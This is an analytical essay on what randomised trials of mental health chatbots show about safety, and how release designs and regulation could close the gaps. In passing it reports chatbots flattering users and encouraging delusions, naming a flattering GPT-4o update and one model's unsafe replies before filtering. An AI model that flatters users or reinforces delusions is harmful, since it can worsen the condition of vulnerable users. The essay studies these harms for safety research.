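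The question "What does heavy use do?" is also incomplete. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss two imaginary policies for getting everyone to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. One has everybody below that level exercise for exactly 30 minutes. The other has each of them exercise for an amount of time typical of similar people who already exercise enough. A chatbot company could likewise stop every conversation after an hour a day, or somehow get heavy users to adopt the habits of similar light users. These policies could have different effects. Researchers can't predict either effect from a correlation between hours of use and loneliness unless they have accounted for everything that influences both use and loneliness.

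Angelucci and colleagues avoided part of the problem in their trial of Mindsurf by randomly assigning access to the app and letting participants decide how much to use it. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used the app, but only 36% were still active at two months. The trial's result reflects those choices, so it should carry over to customers who use the app in a similar way. However, the women got the premium version for free, while customers normally have to pay for anything beyond the mood diary, including the chatbot. Women who pay may be keener or may use it for longer.

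### Harms outside the outcome measures

The transport formula applies only to outcomes that a trial recorded. A depression score can stand in for another outcome only if a chatbot affects both in the same direction, and that may not be true of some of the most serious harms. A person entering a manic episode can feel energetic and confident, so their score on a questionnaire about low mood might improve.

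Angelucci and colleagues measured more outcomes than most trials do, including severe symptoms, loneliness and sleep. Sleep improved among women with access to Mindsurf. Morrin and colleagues emphasise lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as two of the dangers of chatbots. The trial is evidence that a restricted therapy app, used lightly, does not cause either on average among women. It can't rule out these effects in a small minority of users, and it did not test general-purpose models.

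### Five claims, from narrow to broad

How far trial evidence goes depends on which claim it has to support. Each claim below needs the assumptions listed above it as well as its own:

| Claim | Assumptions it adds | Support from existing trials |
|---|---|---|
| The tested product helped the tested group on average | The trial was valid | Good for Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf |
| The same product will help similar people after its release | The version stays the same, people use it in similar ways, and no unmeasured difference matters | Fair for Mindsurf, weaker for the others |
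| The same product is safe for everyone | Excluded people respond like participants, or differ only within stated limits | Weak |
| A general-purpose model is safe in ordinary use | Another model, other safeguards and open-ended use make no important difference | Very weak from therapy trials; some from trials of general-purpose models |
| A chatbot causes no rare, severe harm | The trials were large and long enough and recorded such harm | None |

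Self-reported symptoms leave some doubt even about the tested groups, but three separate research teams found benefits.

The economist Charles Manski's definition of external validity, quoted by Pearl and Bareinboim, is a suitable standard for release to similar people. It requires the treated group's outcomes to have the same distribution as they would in an actual programme. The Mindsurf trial comes closest to meeting this standard because it tested a commercial app with its own safety staff and let the women decide how much to use it. The remaining doubts are about the app's price, the $15 paid to participants, and whether women who ignored the advertisement would have responded the same way. Anyone making this claim for Therabot would also have to keep the staff who read its replies, or show that removing them would not change the outcomes.

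Safety for everyone is much harder to establish, even for the same product. The bounds show that excluded people can be seriously harmed even when the average result is good. Mindsurf's researchers listed no psychiatric exclusions, which is an advantage here, but they enrolled only distressed Mexican women aged 18 to 50 and did not report separate results for people with a history of psychosis.

Trials of therapy chatbots provide almost no evidence that general-purpose models are safe. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the Therabot team as writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The trials of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Llama are more relevant, but they covered brief, scheduled conversations. Luettgau and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their results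 that AI advice is "generically safe".

Published wording is sometimes broader than the evidence. The title *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe* covers a whole category of products, but Hull and colleagues studied 305 users of one product without a comparison group. Their abstract uses the more careful phrase "initial evidence". *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot study in which therapists could monitor every exchange and no participant reported feeling worse because of the chatbot. It concludes that services can start using well-safeguarded chatbots "without immediate harm". The references to safeguards and immediate harm keep this conclusion close to what the researchers observed. The plural "chatbots" extends it beyond the one they tested, although the paper also cites studies of other products.

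### The same argument in reverse

Critics of therapy chatbots can overreach in the same way. The lawsuits and case reports about general-purpose models mostly concern open-ended use without clinical supervision. Treating them as evidence that a supervised therapy chatbot is unsafe assumes that supervision, restrictions and amount of use make no difference. Critics rightly reject that assumption when someone cites a therapy trial in defence of ChatGPT. Diel and colleagues stress that, even for ChatGPT itself, such reports are not representative of the population and do not establish causes.

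Some evidence suggests that differences between products matter. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, finds serious safety deficiencies in unsupervised consumer chatbots and better results for purpose-built systems that involve clinicians, including Therabot. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their participants and methods. The review also found that 78% of the studies reported inadequate crisis detection, but this figure does not measure how often chatbots missed a crisis.

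Harm from general-purpose models is still a good reason to test therapy products built on similar technology. One chat log is enough to show that a language model can encourage a delusion, a possibility that no number of harmless conversations can rule out. Ash's model, which its developers trained for mental health, failed in about one reply in eight before filtering. Olisaeloka and colleagues warn that without common standards for testing and for reporting harm, purpose-built chatbots may offer no meaningful safety advantage over general-purpose ones. But deciding that a particular supervised product is unsafe requires evidence about that product.

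### What several small averages add up to

A defender of general-purpose chatbots could reply that no trial exactly matches public use, so these objections would rule out learning anything from trials. Studies of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, Llama and Replika found little or no average effect on mental health or social life in most of their comparisons. So did Perlis and colleagues' survey analysis, in which people chose how to use chatbots. If ordinary use did great harm on average, at least one of these studies should have detected it.

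This is largely right as an argument about averages. The studies have different weaknesses, so a flaw that hides harm in one may not hide it in another. For example, the survey analysis lacked random assignment, but its participants were not following a researcher's schedule. However, the evidence is less varied than the number of studies suggests, because several trials only compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another and would all miss a harm common to both.

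A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether studies share flaws. Someone begins with a 10% probability that ordinary use causes large average harm. A study has a 90% chance of finding a small effect if there is no such harm, and a 40% chance of finding one even if there is. If three studies with independent flaws all find small effects, the probability of large average harm falls to about 1%. If the studies share their flaws so completely that they always agree, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability falls only to about 5%.

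A small average effect also limits how many people a chatbot can have badly harmed. If the evidence rules out an average worsening of more than 0.5 points on a depression scale, and nobody benefits, the chatbot can have made at most 5% of users worse by 10 points or more. But 5% of 800 million users is 40 million people, and the number could be higher if other users benefited, because their improvement would offset the harm in the average.

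A small average effect in these studies is almost no evidence against severe harm to one user in 10,000, because a study of a few thousand people is about equally likely to find a small average effect whether or not such harm exists. Someone who thought that harm had a 10% probability before reading all of these studies should still put it close to 10% afterward.

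## Study designs that would narrow the gap

Researchers could study people using the chatbots they already use, randomise one thing about that use, such as a nudge, a release date or a safeguard, and leave the rest alone. Repeating the existing trials with more participants would leave most of these gaps open, because researchers would still recruit screened volunteers and tell them how much to chat.

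### Nudging people to use a chatbot less

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly assign a push towards more or less use and let people respond as they like. In 2018, for example, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random subset of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

Comparing everyone as assigned gives the effect of the push. Dividing by the change in use gives the effect on the people who responded to it:

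effect of heavy use = (difference in average outcome) / (difference in share of heavy users)

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's regular users talk to it for more than an hour a day. Among those offered money to cut down, only 20% talk to it that long, and the average loneliness score is 0.2 points lower. The estimated effect of heavy use is the difference in loneliness divided by the difference in the share of heavy users, or 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 points.

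Lonely people's preference for heavy use cannot explain this result, because the offer was assigned at random. But the calculation assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by moving people below an hour a day. That would be false if the money itself cheered people up, or if some became less lonely by cutting down from four hours to two. The 2-point estimate also applies only to people who cut down for the money, and someone who depends on the chatbot may refuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing everyone by assigned group as the main result and using the estimate for people who complied as a secondary check.

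A trial that only encourages people to change their chatbot use must be very large if few of them respond. If one person in ten does, the average difference between the groups is a tenth of the effect on those who respond, and the trial needs about 100 times as many people as one that could set everyone's use directly. A chatbot company could run a trial that large inside its own app, but it would not see what users did after moving to a rival.

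### Staged releases

Companies can release a new model or safeguard to some users before others. If chance decides the order, the release becomes a trial:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old version | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old version | Old version | New | New |
| Group C | Old version | Old version | Old version | New |

In a stepped-wedge design, groups of users switch to the new version of a chatbot at different times until everyone has it. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, described such designs to advisers of the US regulator FDA, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Researchers compare the groups within the same month, since people's moods may change over the course of the study for other reasons. The comparison ends once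 everyone has the new version, so the design misses slow harms unless the company keeps a small group on the old version for longer.

A study comparing two versions of a deployed chatbot would include the suicidal and psychotic users whom trials exclude. But because it would measure only the difference between the versions, it would not detect a harm that both cause equally.

When OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update, it could have included a short questionnaire about mood, sleep and time spent with other people. To detect whether a harm had doubled from one in 10,000 people to two, a company would need answers from about 235,000 people per group. If 5% of users respond, it would have to ask 4.7 million per group, which is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The people most affected may still be the least likely to answer.

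Researchers would have to get data on deaths from official records, and even ChatGPT barely has enough users for a study that measures them. At the international average rate, about one person in 100,000 dies by suicide in four weeks. Detecting a 10% increase over that time would take about 165 million users per group.

### Following the people who stay out

Researchers can also enrol a broad cohort of chatbot users, whatever their psychiatric history, invite eligible members into a trial, and keep asking everyone else the same questions. In the first phase of the Sona study by Glasner and colleagues, 1,388 people completed the prescreening but only 624 completed the first questionnaires. This design would try to follow the other 764 as well.

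The cohort would show how common each effect modifier is among people outside the trial. It would also help researchers estimate the confounding in comparisons between people who chose how much to use the chatbot. Suppose heavy use raises a distress score by 0.1 points in the trial. Among eligible people who declined to take part, heavy users' scores rise by 0.5 points more than light users' scores. If decliners respond to heavy use as trial participants do, confounding accounts for the other 0.4 points. Among ineligible people with a history of psychosis, the difference between heavy and light users is 1.2 points. If confounding is equally strong in this group, heavy use raises their distress by 0.8 points.

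That second assumption could easily be wrong, because becoming psychotic may itself lead people to chat all night. If confounding accounted for 1.1 of the 1.2 points, the effect would be 0.1 points, as in the trial. The design therefore gives a range of estimates for a group that ordinary trials have no data on.

Recruitment is the main practical obstacle, since people who decline to join a trial may also decline to join a cohort study. Researchers who follow high-risk people must also respond when someone reports a crisis, and their response changes what they are trying to observe.

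### Bridging studies after updates

Drug companies use bridging studies to extend trial results to a new region without repeating the whole programme. A chatbot developer could likewise compare each new version with the tested one in a short randomised trial.

Suppose Therabot's developers want to preserve its 3.5-point advantage on the depression scale and will accept a loss of less than 1 point. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the versions are in fact equally good, the number needed per group is

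n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 1² ≈ 390

That makes 780 people, almost four times as many as in the original trial. Accepting a loss of up to 2 points would require only about 100 people per group, but would risk losing more than half of the benefit.

Small losses can also add up. If each of four updates made the chatbot 0.9 points worse than the version before, every update would be within the limit, but together they would wipe out the benefit. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the original, which has to remain available. A developer that rents its model from another company may not be able to keep the original available. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to updates made by an outside model supplier,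 for instance through contracts or technical controls.

A study of this size cannot show that a rare harm has stayed rare. For that, developers need large tests of the chatbot's replies.

### Replaying real conversations

Simulated users may not write like real ones. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by taking a random sample of real conversations, stopping each one just before a reply, and having a chatbot's new version write that reply. In shadow deployment, a related method, the new version answers live messages but users see only the old version's replies. Neither method exposes anyone to an untested model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists both among five methods the agency is considering for confirming laboratory results.

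Because crises are rare, researchers would deliberately include more of the conversations that a detector has flagged, then weight the results. Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of conversations. The new version gives a bad reply in 400 of 5,000 flagged conversations and in one of 5,000 unflagged ones. The overall rate is

0.0015 × 0.08 + 0.9985 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0003

or about 32 bad replies per 100,000 conversations. The single unflagged case accounts for 20 of those 32. A company that tested only flagged conversations would miss most of the estimated problem, and one that tested too few unflagged conversations would have almost no idea of its size.

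Replaying a logged conversation with a new version of the model tests only its next reply. The user had been talking to the old version, and a more cautious model might have changed the direction of the conversation much earlier. Researchers could have a simulated user continue after the new reply, but the user's later messages would then be invented.

People also wrote these messages in private, and removing names is not enough when the story identifies someone. Outside researchers could send their test to the company, which would run it on its own servers and return only totals. An auditor would need to check that the sample was random. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT asked the agency to require developers to offer an interface through which independent researchers could test their models. Even with that interface, researchers would still need access to the conversations.

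### What researchers can randomise among people at high risk

A randomised trial is hard to defend unless informed people are uncertain which group will do better. This rules out assigning suicidal or psychotic people to a chatbot without its safeguards. But researchers can give everyone the existing safeguards and add a new one for a randomly chosen half.

It is often unclear whether a new safeguard will help. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that a chatbot that ends a conversation to be safe may be abandoning someone in a crisis. The paper is from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies.

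The Sona study left open whether text messages explain why clinicians reached 42% of the people who triggered alerts in the second phase, up from 31% in the first, because the second phase also had longer clinical hours and admitted only people with at least mild symptoms. Researchers could test this by texting a random half of the people who trigger an alert, while everyone still gets phone calls, emails and crisis numbers. To detect a difference of 11 percentage points, they would need about 300 people per group, which means enrolling about 2,300 people at the second phase's rate of alerts.

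A clinician's call can prevent a crisis unrelated to the chatbot, so the success of such a safeguard would not necessarily show that the chatbot had been doing harm. Changing only the chatbot's replies would be more informative. If fewer users became severely delusional once a model stopped agreeing with delusions, the old replies must have been making some people worse.

Companies have reasons not to run such a trial. Withholding a safeguard from half of users is hard to justify once a company suspects that it works, and a finding of harm could be used in a lawsuit. A staged release is easier to defend when there are too few clinicians to offer the safeguard to everyone at once.

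### The 2026 guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 recommendations for trials that randomly assign people to use AI. None deals specifically with the model version, but the accompanying text includes advice to keep the same version throughout a study, to report the exact model, settings and prompts, and not to assume that the results hold for later models.

Guideline 6 requires researchers to distinguish the people they studied from the target population and to state when readers should not extrapolate. The paper also gives a template for stating results. For Therabot, the statement would be roughly: "Among US adults with clinical symptoms who met the entry rules, four weeks' access to Therabot, with staff reading every reply, lowered depression scores by 3.5 points more than a waiting list did. Any wider conclusion needs more evidence." The template also requires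 a confidence interval. A claim such as "mental health generative AI is safe" does not fit the template, which is a typical sign of overreach according to the paper.

Under the guidelines, researchers should choose categories of harm in advance, ask every group the same questions, report all harms, not only the statistically significant ones, and treat uneven dropout between groups as a possible sign of harm. Following these recommendations would have made most of the chatbot trials more informative about safety.

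The paper's recommendation to replace the usual 5% significance threshold with 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects fits safety research less well. The stricter threshold guards against false discoveries, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same power, and without them a real harm would more often count as unproven. The paper allows a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also suggests equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that any difference is smaller than a stated limit. A safety claim should have to meet that standard, because a small trial can easily find "no significant difference".

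The guidelines are voluntary and mainly concern human performance, such as coding or diagnosis. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### Device rules and general-purpose chatbots

FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, including a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They wanted control groups more rigorous than a waiting list, as few exclusions as possible, measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms, and a count of the safety events the device misses. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision. After release, they wanted companies to watch for changes in performance and for overuse, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

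This advice addresses many of the weaknesses of the existing trials, but it does not bind FDA, and the chair said that the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools. In the United States, a product's legal status depends largely on its intended use. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims can argue that its product is not a device, even if a million people a week tell it about suicidal plans, but a company that builds a restricted chatbot to treat depression cannot. The rules can therefore require more evidence for restricted chatbots than for general-purpose ones, even though the restricted ones have more safeguards.

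Several speakers at the meeting objected to this division. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that wellness products and medical devices overlap and that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, replied that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and that existing rules cover them.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in all areas of medicine. According to Covington, the FDA would judge the finished device rather than the underlying model alone, and is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would cover real users and later versions, which trials rarely do. But without a comparison group, it would have the same weakness as OpenAI's counts of distressed users. Accepting more uncertainty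 before release therefore makes most sense if companies randomise their releases.

The paper does not settle which chatbots count as devices. The accompanying web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), published on an app maker's website, reports that FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and that none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

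The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency similarly wrote in 2023 that a language model intended only for general purposes, whose developer makes no medical claims, is unlikely to be a medical device, while one adapted for medical purposes probably is. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, the agency also considers the intended purpose and how much the software does.

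FDA's advisers were most concerned about young people. They wanted large paediatric trials and continuous clinical oversight before anyone under 22 used even a prescription chatbot. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had already asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

### Reports of harm and the data behind them

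In the United States, medical device makers must report to the FDA any deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, but makers of general-purpose chatbots that are not medical devices have no such duty for those products.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, fills a small part of this gap. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This definition could include ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

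The law does not require chatbot operators to report deaths or injuries. A count of crisis referrals is a poor substitute because it can be high if a chatbot mentions a hotline in every sad conversation and zero if it misses every crisis. The count would be more useful alongside the number of users and an independent estimate of missed crises.

No single organisation holds everything that researchers would need:

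| Information | Who holds it | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and hours of use | The company | Summaries from automatic classifiers, and chats that users donate |
| The version and safeguards each user had | The company | Release dates and general descriptions |
| Results of tests on users | The company | Almost nothing about health |
| Diagnoses and hospital admissions | Health services | Studies of records that seldom mention chatbots |
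| Deaths and their causes | Public registries | Totals with no link to chatbot use |

OpenAI has released some of this through its counts of distressed users, its trial with MIT and the chat patterns it gave Transluce. It has not released the rates of unsafe replies behind its percentage improvements. Saltz and Leibowicz write that AI companies develop their safeguards largely in isolation and share little because of legal and competitive worries. They call for ways to study users' behaviour and the effectiveness of safeguards while preserving privacy.

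Researchers could ask users for permission to link their chatbot accounts to their medical records. An independent body could hold the combined data, so that neither the company nor the hospital sees the other's records. The people who agree would not be typical, and someone who believes the chatbot is being watched may be especially likely to refuse. The company could still report how those who refused differ in age, hours of use and flagged conversations, which would help researchers start to weight the results.
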